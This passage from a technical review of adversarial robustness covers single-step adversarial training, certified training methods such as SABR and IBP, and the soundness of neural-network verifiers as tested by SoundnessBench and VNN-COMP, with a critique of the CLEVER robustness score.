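Researchers disagree about why the noise helps. Wang, Xu and Wang attribute the benefit to variety. In their view, random starts widen the space of perturbations, so that training covers some of those PGD would find. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that the random start helps mainly by shrinking the perturbation. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, so a single step is then less likely to overshoot. For noise up to ε and a step α of at most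 2ε, the average squared change per coordinate is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

With α = 1.25ε this is 0.79ε², which makes the perturbation about 11% shorter than FGSM's.

In the long-step variant, a step of at least 2ε takes every coordinate with a non-zero gradient to a limit, so the start is still random but the perturbation is as long as FGSM's. De Palma and colleagues note that this version had already been shown to collapse on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. A random start is therefore not enough to prevent collapse, which favours the argument about length.

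N-FGSM is evidence against the idea that random starts prevent the collapse by shortening perturbations. Its perturbations are about 53% longer than FGSM's, yet it resists the collapse at larger radii than random-start FGSM does. De Jorge and colleagues attribute this to the noise itself, which they say implicitly regularises the loss by encouraging a smoother surface. Their explanation agrees with work that links the collapse to a loss that is far from linear near the training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises differences in direction between the gradients at the clean image and at a randomly perturbed copy.

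The last column of the table may reconcile these results, because the two variants that collapse easily train only at corners of the ball, while the two more resistant ones leave many coordinates between the limits. In the one-dimensional example, N-FGSM lands between 0 and 1, under the peak, in about 31% of draws, and training on such points would tend to flatten the peak. Four variants are too few to establish that this explains the difference, and PGD resists the collapse even though most of its coordinates also end at a limit. However, PGD is also protected by recomputing the gradient along the way, which lets it stop at a peak that FGSM would jump over.

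Even N-FGSM, with its added noise, becomes vulnerable to the collapse as ε grows. To prevent the collapse at larger ε, researchers have added penalties on the loss surface, which take more computation, or looked for better starting points.

### Random output directions

Wang, Xu and Wang adapted ODI, which moves the starting point along a random combination of logits. Their version, random diversified initialization, takes one or two such steps with random step sizes, followed by a single FGSM step. The initial perturbation is either fresh noise or the perturbation from the previous update, which was made for a different image.

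They trained a PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with ε = 8/255.

| First perturbation | Output-direction steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 0 | 84.01% | 45.25% | 26 |
| Fresh noise | 1 | 87.19% | 44.05% | 41 |
| Fresh noise | 2 | 86.40% | 45.57% | 55 |
| Carried over | 0 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 25 |
| Carried over | 1 | 85.02% | 45.26% | 40 |
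| Carried over | 2 | 88.12% | 45.93% | 54 |

With fresh noise, taking two steps in a random output direction doubled the training time and raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.32 points, and taking one step lowered accuracy under PGD. Two steps raised clean accuracy more, by 2.4 points. With the carried-over perturbation, two steps raised accuracy under PGD by 3.56 points, but the result was only 0.68 points higher than with plain noise. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the carried-over version with one step reached 88.63% accuracy under PGD, compared with 88.34% for random-start FGSM and 89.04% for PGD training.

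Neither the method of Wang, Xu and Wang nor plain random-start FGSM collapsed in this test, so the results can't show that their method solves catastrophic overfitting, as they conclude. A test at a larger radius or over more epochs would have shown whether the new start prevents a collapse that a random start does not.

The modest benefit is less surprising because ODI helps mainly when an attack is restarted many times, and training usually runs the attack only once per image in each update.

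### Learned and stored perturbations

A second approach chooses a starting point specific to each image. FGSM-SDI, from *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, trains a generator alongside the classifier to produce an initial perturbation. The generator has to keep learning because each training update changes the classifier it attacks, whereas SPARK trains its generator against fixed public encoders.

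FGSM-PGI, from *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, uses stored perturbations from earlier epochs as starting points in the next one, so it needs no generator. If the network changes little between epochs, the old perturbation is still close to an effective one, and one new step can improve it. Over many epochs, these steps add up to something like a multi-step attack, though each update uses only one attack gradient.

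The method instead needs memory to store a perturbation for each training image. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, this takes about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes per value. For the version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images, it takes about 63 gigabytes. FGSM-UAP avoids storing one perturbation per image by keeping a small set of universal perturbations that many images share.

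In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) compared many of these methods on CIFAR-10, though not FGSM-SDI. They trained a ResNet18 for 100 epochs with ε = 8/255 and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Where the attack starts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | noise within the ball | 84.32% | 43.34% | 0.86 |
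| N-FGSM | wider noise | 81.21% | 45.17% | 0.58 |
| FGSM-UAP | shared perturbations | 81.62% | 47.75% | 1.18 |
| FGSM-PGI | perturbations from earlier epochs | 81.48% | 48.41% | 0.89 |
| PGD, 10 steps | noise within the ball | 81.53% | 48.33% | 2.34 |

FGSM-PGI matched ten-step PGD in under 40% of the time. Its lead of 0.08 percentage points over PGD is about eight test images, too few to mean much, but it beat N-FGSM by 3.2 points and random-start FGSM by 5.1. The running times are only a rough guide, because N-FGSM and random-start FGSM compute the same number of gradients and the difference between 0.58 and 0.86 hours probably comes from the code or settings.

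For each method, You and Lee kept the version of the network that was most robust to ten-step PGD on a validation set. If catastrophic overfitting began in epoch 80, the table would report the network's accuracy from before then. The figures therefore measure how robust each method can make a network, but not how reliably it avoids catastrophic overfitting.

You and Lee also tested how much a different training loss could add. Write f(x) for the logits of the clean image and f(x′) for those of the attacked one. They replaced the loss at the attacked image with

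L(f(x)) + (f(x′) − f(x))·∇L(f(x)) + ¼‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the logits. This is never smaller than the cross-entropy at x′, and it penalises large changes in the logits. It is an upper bound only for that one point, so it certifies nothing about the rest of the ball.

Using this loss throughout training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM and from 48.33% to 49.91% for PGD. It made almost no difference to FGSM-PGI and FGSM-UAP, which already had informed starts. A better start and a smoother loss may therefore provide partly the same benefit in single-step training. Accuracy for random-start FGSM fell to 38.48%, which You and Lee attribute to its poor adversarial examples. N-FGSM also builds its examples from noise and one gradient, so this explanation needs more support.

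### Training with the interval attack

A stronger attack is not always practical for training. Wang and colleagues, who built the interval attack, used it to train a small MNIST network with ε = 0.3. Training took about 15.5 hours to reach an estimated robust accuracy of 80%, 47 times as long as PGD training, which reached that level in about 20 minutes and soon converged to 89.3%.

The interval attack propagates bounds through the network many times for each image. An evaluation runs the attack once per image, while training repeats it in every epoch. Training with the interval attack had not converged after 12 hours, so the experiment measured how fast training progressed, not the network's final robustness. Wang and colleagues expected the difference in speed to widen on larger networks.

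They recommended training on the bounds themselves, since lowering the upper bound on the loss far enough proves that no counterexample exists.

### A small box around the attacked point

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the perturbation ball. Its simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP) training, propagates intervals for the whole ball through the network. Because the intervals are loose, the network loses much of its accuracy on clean images when it is trained to make the bound small.

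Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, proposed a compromise called SABR, which bounds only a small box inside the ball and uses an attack to decide where to put it:

1. Run PGD and take the point with the highest loss.
2. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1 and set the radius of the box to λε.
3. Move the point inwards until it is within (1 − λ)ε of the original image in every coordinate. This point is the centre of the box.
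4. Propagate intervals for the box and train on the resulting loss.

Suppose ε is 8 grey levels and λ is 0.25. A pixel that PGD has raised by 8 levels moves back to 6 above its original value, and the box covers increases of 4 to 8 levels. The box still contains the attacked point and never extends beyond the ball.

The fraction λ determines how much the attack affects training. As λ approaches 0, the box shrinks to the attacked point and the method becomes adversarial training. At λ = 1, the box must be centred on the original image, so the attack has no effect and the method is IBP training. On CIFAR-10, a box with λ = 0.05 occupies only 0.05³⁰⁷² of the ball's volume, so it can miss nearly every counterexample if the attack puts it in the wrong place.

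Small boxes help because interval errors grow quickly. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers made the intervals 10 to 100 times as wide. They also proved that, when a ReLU layer's inputs are more often negative than positive, the average output width grows more than proportionally with the input width. Halving the box's width before such a layer therefore more than halves its average width afterward.

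The loss over the small box is not a sound bound for the whole ball, because the worst point may be outside the box. A verifier therefore checks the full ball after training to certify robustness. Müller and colleagues used MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, and compared SABR with published results for IBP training.

| Dataset | ε | IBP, clean | IBP, certified | SABR, clean | SABR, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
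| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.67% | 93.10% | 98.75% | 93.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 66.84% | 52.85% | 79.24% | 62.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.94% | 34.97% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 25.92% | 17.87% | 28.85% | 20.46% |

SABR's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10 points higher than IBP's at the smaller radius and almost the same at the larger one. Part of the 10-point gain comes from comparing SABR with an older IBP result. *Expressive Losses*, by De Palma and colleagues, lists later results that Mao and colleagues obtained on a wider network, where IBP reaches 56.18% and SABR 63.28%, a gap of about 7 points.

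SABR training leaves far fewer ReLU units for the verifier to resolve than adversarial training does. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval bounds left 65.5% of the ReLU units in a PGD-trained network undecided between on and off, compared with 3.67% after SABR training and 1.18% after IBP training.

The best box size depends on the verifier, and a stronger verifier lets training use smaller boxes and rely more on the attack. When Müller and colleagues shrank the boxes by reducing λ from 1, the accuracy certified with interval bounds fell quickly. The accuracy certified by MN-BaB, a stronger verifier, first rose because the networks became more accurate, then fell when the boxes were too small to keep the networks verifiable.

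### Mixing the two losses

An alternative to shrinking the region is to bound the whole ball and reduce the weight of that bound. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if one parameter α moves it continuously from the attack loss at α = 0 to the bound loss at α = 1. SABR qualifies, with λ as the parameter. They added three simpler members:

- CC-IBP averages the margins at the attacked point with the lower bounds on the margins, then computes the loss.
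- MTL-IBP averages the losses: (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_bound.
- Exp-IBP averages their logarithms, which gives L_attack^(1−α) · L_bound^α.

MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP behave very differently when the bounds are loose. With an attack loss of 1, a bound loss of 100 and α = 0.1, the combined loss is 10.9 for MTL-IBP and 1.6 for Exp-IBP. If the bound loss rises to 10,000, the combined loss is about 1,001 for MTL-IBP and 2.5 for Exp-IBP. Interval bounds in deep networks can be enormous early in training, and the bound loss is then less likely to outweigh the attack loss with Exp-IBP.

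On TinyImageNet, CC-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 26.39%, far above the 20.46% published for SABR. De Palma and colleagues then tuned SABR themselves and got 25.85%. Most of the apparent advantage of the new loss therefore came from better settings. (They chose settings on the evaluation images, as is common in this field, so all these figures may be slightly optimistic.)

The bound term can also prevent catastrophic overfitting. In the PreActResNet18 experiments described above, De Palma, Durand and colleagues added MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP to plain FGSM training from the clean image. Either one prevented the collapse at both 8/255 and 24/255 without a random start. ForwAbs, a penalty that needs less computation, also prevented it. ForwAbs estimates how wide the intervals can become by passing the width of the ball through the absolute values of the weights in one extra forward pass.

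Preventing the collapse can make the network less robust if the bound term is too strong. At 8/255, Exp-IBP prevented the collapse only when it forced the bounds to be very tight, and the network was less robust to attacks than with the other two methods. At 24/255, Exp-IBP gave the most robust network of the three. At that radius, certified training techniques combined with N-FGSM also produced networks that were more robust under AutoAttack than those from five-step PGD training, and they used less computation.

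### How the attack affects certified accuracy

In *Expressive Losses*, De Palma and colleagues compared three options for the attack inside CC-IBP and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10: the clean image with no attack, random-start FGSM with a long step, and eight-step PGD. The table shows the certified accuracy.

| ε | Loss | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 38.80% | 62.94% | 63.78% |
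| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.09% | 62.67% | 63.24% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 33.21% | 35.27% | 35.17% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 33.62% | 35.44% | 35.19% |

At the smaller radius, using an attack added more than 24 points, while replacing FGSM with PGD added less than one. The comparison with no attack is not exact, because De Palma and colleagues raised α in the runs without an attack to make the networks easier to verify. At the larger radius, α is high, so the training loss depends mostly on the bound and the attack matters much less. FGSM was slightly ahead of PGD there, by no more than 0.25 points. This difference could be chance, since four runs of CC-IBP with FGSM at this radius ranged from 34.73% to 35.34%.

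Training also took longer with PGD. CC-IBP at 2/255 took 2.6 hours without an attack, 3.0 with FGSM and 4.9 with PGD. De Palma and colleagues prefer FGSM for most benchmarks.

De Palma and colleagues also changed the length of the FGSM step, which affects how much of the random start remains. With their usual step of 10ε, the start affects the result only by changing the signs of the gradient. With a step of 1.25ε, more than a third of the coordinates keep some of the noise. The longer step gave higher certified accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.50 points, and lower clean accuracy, by 0.7 to 1.0 points. (The certified accuracy figures contradict the text that accompanies them.) Training did not collapse with either step, although ordinary adversarial training had collapsed with the longer one. De Palma and colleagues suspect that the bound term prevented collapse.

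These comparisons suggest that there is little to gain from an informed start such as FGSM-PGI's, at least where moving from one step to eight makes so little difference. They don't measure that gain directly, because none of them changes the starting point alone.

Another result casts doubt on whether the attack has to find the worst point in the ball. For ε = 2/255, De Palma and colleagues let the attack search a ball of radius 4.2/255. When they trained SABR this way with λ = 0.01, the centre of the box could be almost 4.2 grey levels from the original image, more than twice the radius the verifier later checked. The network reached 79.69% clean and 63.33% certified accuracy, both higher than in the original SABR result. Müller and colleagues had attributed SABR's success to the box containing the inputs with the worst loss, but here the box could lie entirely outside the ball of radius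 2/255.

De Palma and colleagues also compared the training losses with a close estimate of the worst-case loss, computed by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per wrong class. The training loss closest to this estimate often did not produce the best network. The losses that produced better networks were above the estimate at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and below it at 8/255. So a starting point that brings the attack closer to the true maximum does not necessarily make the trained network easier to certify.

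## What failed attacks say about robustness certificates

Claims that a network is robust rest either on failed attacks or on a verifier's proof. An attack from a better starting point may find an adversarial example that earlier attacks missed, which would refute a claim based on their failure. It cannot refute a proof from a verifier that works correctly, but it may find a counterexample if the verifier has an error.

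| Claim about an input | If another attack fails | If an attack finds a valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| No attack so far has broken it | the claim becomes slightly stronger | the input is broken, and measured robust accuracy falls |
| A sound verifier has certified it | nothing changes, because failure was certain | cannot happen |
| A verifier that may have errors has certified it | the certificate gains a little support | the certificate is false, and the verifier is unsound |

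Weak starting points inflate measured robust accuracy, but they do not change how many inputs a verifier certifies.

Suppose that PGD leaves 620 of 1,000 images unbroken, that better starting points reduce this to 570, and that a verifier certifies 400 as robust. The 50 newly broken images were never robust, so if any of them is among the 400, the verifier has an error. To find such an error, an evaluator has to check whether each broken image was certified, because comparing the totals would only show that 400 is less than 570.

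A low training loss from a method such as SABR is not a certificate either, because SABR bounds only part of the ball.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose a faulty verifier certifies 1,000 inputs and 50 of the certificates are false. An attack that finds an existing counterexample 80% of the time would expose about 40 of them, leaving about 10 false certificates among the remaining 960. An attack that succeeds only 2% of the time would expose about one and leave 49. Even the weak attack has a 64% chance of exposing at least one false certificate, which would prove that the verifier is faulty. But its failure on a particular input is almost no evidence that the certificate for that input is true.

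An attack is even less useful as a check if someone has already removed the inputs it can break. This happened at VNN-COMP 2023, where the α,β-CROWN team's vision-transformer benchmark left out nearly all the images that PGD could break. According to Zhou and colleagues, no participant found a counterexample on the remaining images, and the verifier Marabou reported a proof for each one. Those proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

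PGD's failure on these images could not support Marabou's proofs, because the benchmark included only images on which PGD had failed. The other tools' failure to find counterexamples was also weak evidence, because a tool that runs out of time returns no result that could contradict a proof.

A perfect score on such a hard benchmark was a better warning sign. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tool in the 2025 competition proved 125 of the benchmark's 200 instances, and the next two proved 83 and 67. But a real advance in verification would also produce proofs that no other tool could match, so an evaluator needs inputs with known answers to tell an advance from a bug.

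### Planting counterexamples that PGD misses

Zhou and colleagues created such inputs for SoundnessBench by training small networks to misclassify chosen points and resist attacks everywhere else. Each input is a list of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, with one of two labels assigned at random. The perturbation balls have a radius of 0.2 or 0.5 and do not overlap.

Each network has 20 inputs. Ten receive a planted counterexample, and the other ten are regular inputs, included so that developers cannot assume every proof is false. Zhou and colleagues create a planted point by moving every coordinate up or down at random by 98% to 100% of the radius, which puts the point very near a random corner of the ball. A ball in 25 dimensions has about 34 million corners, and one in 75 dimensions has about 4 × 10²².

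Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first makes the network misclassify the planted points. For a planted point x* with correct class y and chosen wrong class w, it is

max { 0, f_y(x*) − f_w(x*) + 0.01 }

averaged over the planted points. (The printed formula evaluates f_y at the original input, but a misclassification depends on both logits at x*.) The loss reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. Cross-entropy would keep increasing this lead, which Zhou and colleagues found made the planted points more obvious to attacks.

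The second loss comes from adversarial training on all 20 inputs. PGD attacks each input with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, and the network learns to classify the resulting points correctly. This loss conflicts with the first, and training on the newest attack often undoes what the network learned from earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the 300 most recent perturbations for each input and average the cross-entropy over all of them.

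Both techniques were necessary. In tests on four settings of a small convolutional network, training without the 0.01 margin loss hid an average of at most 1.2 of the ten planted points, compared with 5.8 to 10 for the full method. The method hid none when it kept only the latest perturbation or the latest ten.

After training, the 26 networks misclassified all 260 planted points. Zhou and colleagues then attacked the inputs using AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or five million gradients per input. The attacks found no counterexample for 206 of the 260 inputs. At least seven counterexamples stayed hidden in each of 22 networks, and none stayed hidden in one network.

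By the 3/k rule, 1,000 failed runs put the success rate of a single run below about 0.3%. That bound is consistent with all 206 balls containing a counterexample. An attack that started at the planted point would succeed before taking a step, so these failures depend entirely on where the search began.

Zhou and colleagues investigated why the planted points are so hard to find by running PGD on two networks, starting from the planted points and searching for the nearest input that the network classifies correctly. The average distance to that input was 0.00026 for a convolutional network with a radius of 0.5 (about 0.05% of the radius) and 0.00073 for a vision transformer with a radius of 0.2 (about 0.4%). The true distances may be smaller, because PGD does not always find the nearest point.

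If the misclassified region on the first network were a box extending 0.00026 from the planted point in each of the 25 coordinates, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the ball. The real region may extend much further in some directions, but random sampling would still have almost no chance of hitting it. PGD can reach the region only by following a slope that leads there, and training on PGD's end points tends to remove such slopes.

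### The bugs it exposed

Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per input. Any proof for one of the 206 inputs had to be false. The table lists every setting that produced a false proof, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Verifier | Network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting hidden units | average pooling, radius 0.5 | 9 | 9 |
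| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | average pooling, radius 0.5 | 9 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting hidden units | average pooling, radius 0.5 | 9 | 9 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | average pooling, radius 0.5 | 9 | 3 |
| All four of these versions | average pooling, radius 0.2 | 1 | 1 each |
| Marabou 2023 | convolutional with tanh units | 10 | 10 |
| Marabou 2023 | vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 9 |
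| Marabou 2023 | vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 10 |

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from an error in how auto_LiRPA, a library they share, handled average-pooling layers. Such a layer slides a small window over its input and outputs the mean of the values in each window. auto_LiRPA calculated bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. In the SoundnessBench networks, the window moves by a different distance, so the library returned unsound bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to part of the Gurobi solver.

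Agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence if they share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs for the same nine inputs, but they computed their bounds with the same faulty code from the shared library. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, although neither could run on the vision transformers.

A failed attack can still help find such errors if the evaluator checks the values of the network's hidden units. Sound bounds must contain every hidden unit's value at each point the attack visits, so a single value outside its bounds proves that the verifier is wrong, even if the network classifies the point correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier ACT runs this kind of check on sampled inputs. Such a check might have caught the pooling error on an ordinary input, without a counterexample.

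### Reading the falsification figures

Some verifiers also found hidden counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues report success rates averaged over the networks of each type, with every network weighted equally. This can be misleading, because some networks have ten hidden counterexamples and others have one or none. The counts below are those that fit the published averages.

| Network type | Verifier | Published average | Counterexamples found | Actual share |
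|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 65.0% | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| Sigmoid | NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 55.0% | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Sigmoid | Marabou 2024 | 50.0% | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| Five hidden layers | α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 25.0% | 2 of 13 | 15% |
| Average pooling | α,β-CROWN, splitting hidden units | 17.5% | 7 of 20 | 35% |

One sigmoid network has one hidden counterexample and the other has ten. Marabou finds the one in the first network and none in the second, so it scores 100% and 0%, and its average of 50% represents one success in 11. For average pooling, the average is too low because it counts a network with no hidden counterexamples as 0%.

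When α,β-CROWN split hidden units, it found counterexamples for 10 of the 206 inputs (about 5%), gave false proofs on 10 others, and left the remaining 186 undecided.

"Hidden" also depends on the attack. In a repeat test on an average-pooling network, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 56% to 67% of the inputs, depending on the random seed. Zhou and colleagues attribute the variation to random starts in the verifier's built-in PGD. If they are right, a PGD attack with different settings broke more than half of the inputs on which 1,000 restarts had failed. (The test's description of the network does not match the main results, so it is not clear which network this was.)

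### What planted cases leave open

A verifier can pass SoundnessBench and still be faulty. To measure how large an error must be for the benchmark to detect it, Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested the altered verifiers on four convolutional networks.

One test shrank the perturbation ball towards the original input, and the bounds on hidden units towards the units' values at that input. The first false proof appeared only when the ball and bounds had shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and verifier. Another test made the verifiers discard a random share of the new sub-problems at every split, leaving parts of the ball unchecked. The first false claim appeared only when they discarded 38% to 45% of the sub-problems.

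The first result is surprising because every planted point lies at least 98% of the way to the edge of the ball, so a verifier that shrinks the ball by a quarter never checks those points. The damaged verifiers presumably reported no false proofs because their bounds were still too loose to finish a proof within 100 seconds. SoundnessBench therefore tests a verifier only on inputs where it is strong enough to report a proof.

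The benchmark also can't show how often attacks miss counterexamples in ordinary networks. The 206 survivors out of 260 measure how well the training method hides planted points, but most image classifiers learn from real labels and aren't trained to hide a particular error from PGD. BaB-Attack's successes on undecided images are more relevant evidence, but they give only a lower limit on how often attacks miss counterexamples, because the remaining images may have them too.

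### Soundness at VNN-COMP

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a new version of SoundnessBench for VNN-COMP 2025. All 50 instances had counterexamples, so any proof that a property held would be false. Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of scores. In the first, a counterexample was valid only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran the network on it. The second allowed a tolerance of 0.000001.

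| Tool | Claimed proofs | Counterexamples | Points, no tolerance | Points, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 12 | 30 | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA | 18 | 0 | 180 | −2,700 |

Without the tolerance, NeuralSAT and CORA earned ten points for each of their 30 false proofs, because the scoring used the counterexamples that the tools submitted instead of the answers known in advance. Kaulen and colleagues suggest using known answers in future competitions.

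α,β-CROWN's perfect result does not measure its progress since the original benchmark, where it found only about 5% of the hidden counterexamples. The competition used different networks, and its own team had proposed them.

CORA and NeuralSAT did much better on SAT ReLU, another benchmark with known answers. It encodes each of 100 logical formulas as a small network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be true. Only half the formulas can be true, so the benchmark tests proofs as well as counterexamples. CORA, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each answered all 100 correctly. A verifier that passes one benchmark with known answers can therefore still fail another.

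Contradictory answers also earned points on ordinary benchmarks. On the 200 instances of the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the verifier NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so their results must conflict on at least 19 instances. NNV came first on this benchmark with no penalties when scored without the tolerance, but last with 19 penalties when scored with it. NNV's developers describe one of its methods for larger networks as giving only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

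The table gives the number of incorrect results for each tool across the regular benchmarks.

| Tool | No tolerance | Small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The organisers also counted missing counterexamples, so these are not all false proofs. A correct proof can also be penalised because of the tolerance. If the smallest margin in the ball is 0.0000005, the network is robust, but a point with that margin counts as a counterexample under the looser rule. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding errors, and its two penalties appear only with the tolerance, so those proofs may be correct.

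Ladner and colleagues describe a scoring compromise for the 2026 competition. A counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if its input and the network's output both satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that produced the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool is penalized. The competition included a new version of SoundnessBench with two networks and 60 instances.

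Under this rule, an attack should keep lowering the margin after it reaches the first misclassified point, where the margin may be almost zero. The resulting counterexample is more likely to pass a check on another computer and refute a false proof.

A more direct way to check a verifier is to require a proof that a separate program can test. Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Some verifiers already produce proofs, but Zhou and colleagues note that each proof-producing method works only with a particular verifier.

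### Planting examples to test an attack

Planted counterexamples can also test the attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues modify a defended network so that every test input has a counterexample that a competent attack should find. If the attack misses many of these counterexamples, its failure on the original network is poor evidence of robustness.

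They keep every layer of the network except the last, which they replace with a new two-class layer. They train the new layer to put the original input and sampled points near it in one class, and at least one sampled point at the edge of the ball in the other. The attack still has to work through the original layers, so any flat or misleading gradients those layers cause remain.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of those evaluations failed. Stronger attacks that break these defences passed. This suggests that the test measures something relevant to real evaluations, although passing it doesn't guarantee that an attack will find every counterexample in the unmodified network.

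Zimmermann's examples serve the opposite purpose to SoundnessBench's, as Zhou and colleagues point out. SoundnessBench's counterexamples are built to evade strong attacks so that verifiers have to attempt a proof, and missing them is not reason enough to reject PGD. Zimmermann's examples are not meant to withstand strong attacks, so missing them does count against an attack.

An evaluator could also use the test to compare starting points by running the same attack on the modified network from the original image, random noise and ODI starts, and counting the planted examples found from each. If the attack finds them only from ODI starts, then a failed attack from random noise is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

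### Counterexamples from rounding

A verifier with no programming errors can still certify a network that gives a wrong answer in use. Many verifiers prove a statement about exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Two programs can therefore get slightly different logits from the same network and input if they add the same numbers in a different order.

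Rounding error matters when the smallest margin in the ball is close to zero. If the exact margin at some point is 0.0000001 and rounding changes it by 0.000001, the computed answer can be wrong even though the proof is correct for exact arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such points in image classifiers that a complete verifier had certified. A random point in the ball is a poor start because the margin there is usually far larger than any rounding error, so they adjusted the brightness of an image to find two almost identical versions, one that the verifier certified and one for which it returned a counterexample. They moved this counterexample into the ball around the certified version, where its margin was nearly zero, and made small random changes until the rounded computation gave the wrong class.

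Here the verifier supplies the starting point, as in some of the attacks described earlier, but the final search does not follow a gradient. Rounding errors vary irregularly from one input to the next, so the gradient gives no useful direction. The result shows that a certificate can fail for the program that runs the network. Because the images were chosen to be borderline, it doesn't show how often this happens for ordinary certified images.

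Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) extended the argument to deployed networks in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They argue that bounds on a network's exact output do not imply bounds on the output that a particular computer produces. Some verifiers round their bounds outwards to stay sound, but this covers only rounding errors in their own calculations. The deployed network may add numbers in a different order or use a different precision.

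To demonstrate this, they built networks that detect such features of the computing environment and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. This attack needs no search for a good starting point, because the attacker designs the failure into the network. The attack matters most when an evaluator receives a network from someone with a reason to deceive.

Kaulen and colleagues found that, even without a deliberate attack, small differences between computers meant that some counterexamples in VNN-COMP 2025 violated a property on one computer but not on another. A useful report of a counterexample near the boundary therefore includes the input, the margin, the software version and the hardware.

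### Why CLEVER is not a certificate

CLEVER is a robustness score that looks like a certified radius but comes from random sampling. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It starts from a sound principle: if the margin at the original input is h(x), and the margin never changes by more than K per unit of distance within the ball, then

distance to the nearest counterexample ≥ h(x) / K

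as long as h(x)/K is no larger than the ball's radius. For a ball that limits the change in each coordinate, K is the largest value, anywhere in the ball, of the sum of the absolute entries of the margin's gradient.

K is hard to find. CLEVER computes gradients at random points in the ball, records the largest slope in each batch of samples, and fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima. It uses the upper end of the fitted distribution as its estimate of K. If the estimate is too low, the score is too high, and a counterexample can lie inside the supposedly safe radius.

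A variant of the one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let the original input be 0, the radius 1 and the loss

L(x) = 0.4·relu(−x) + 50·relu(x − 0.98)

with a violation wherever L exceeds 0.5. The margin is 0.5 − L(x), which is 0.5 at the original input. The slope is 50 in the last hundredth of the interval, and the violations begin at x = 0.99.

The true K is 50, which gives a correct but very cautious guarantee of safety up to a distance of 0.01. But there is a 37% chance that 100 random samples all miss the steep section. If they do, the largest slope they find is 0.4, which gives a safe distance of 1.25, more than the radius of the whole ball. Fitting a distribution to the sampled slopes does not help, because none of them comes from the steep section.

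More samples would solve the problem in one dimension, but in an image classifier, a steep region near a few corners can fill so little of the ball that no practical number of samples would reach it. The planted points in SoundnessBench show how small such regions can be.

Flat gradients cause the same error more simply, as Goodfellow (2018) argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. If a defence makes the gradient zero at almost every point, the estimated K is close to zero and the CLEVER score becomes very large, although the network may still change its answer within the ball. PGD fails on the same network for the same reason, so a high CLEVER score and a failed PGD attack are not independent evidence of robustness.

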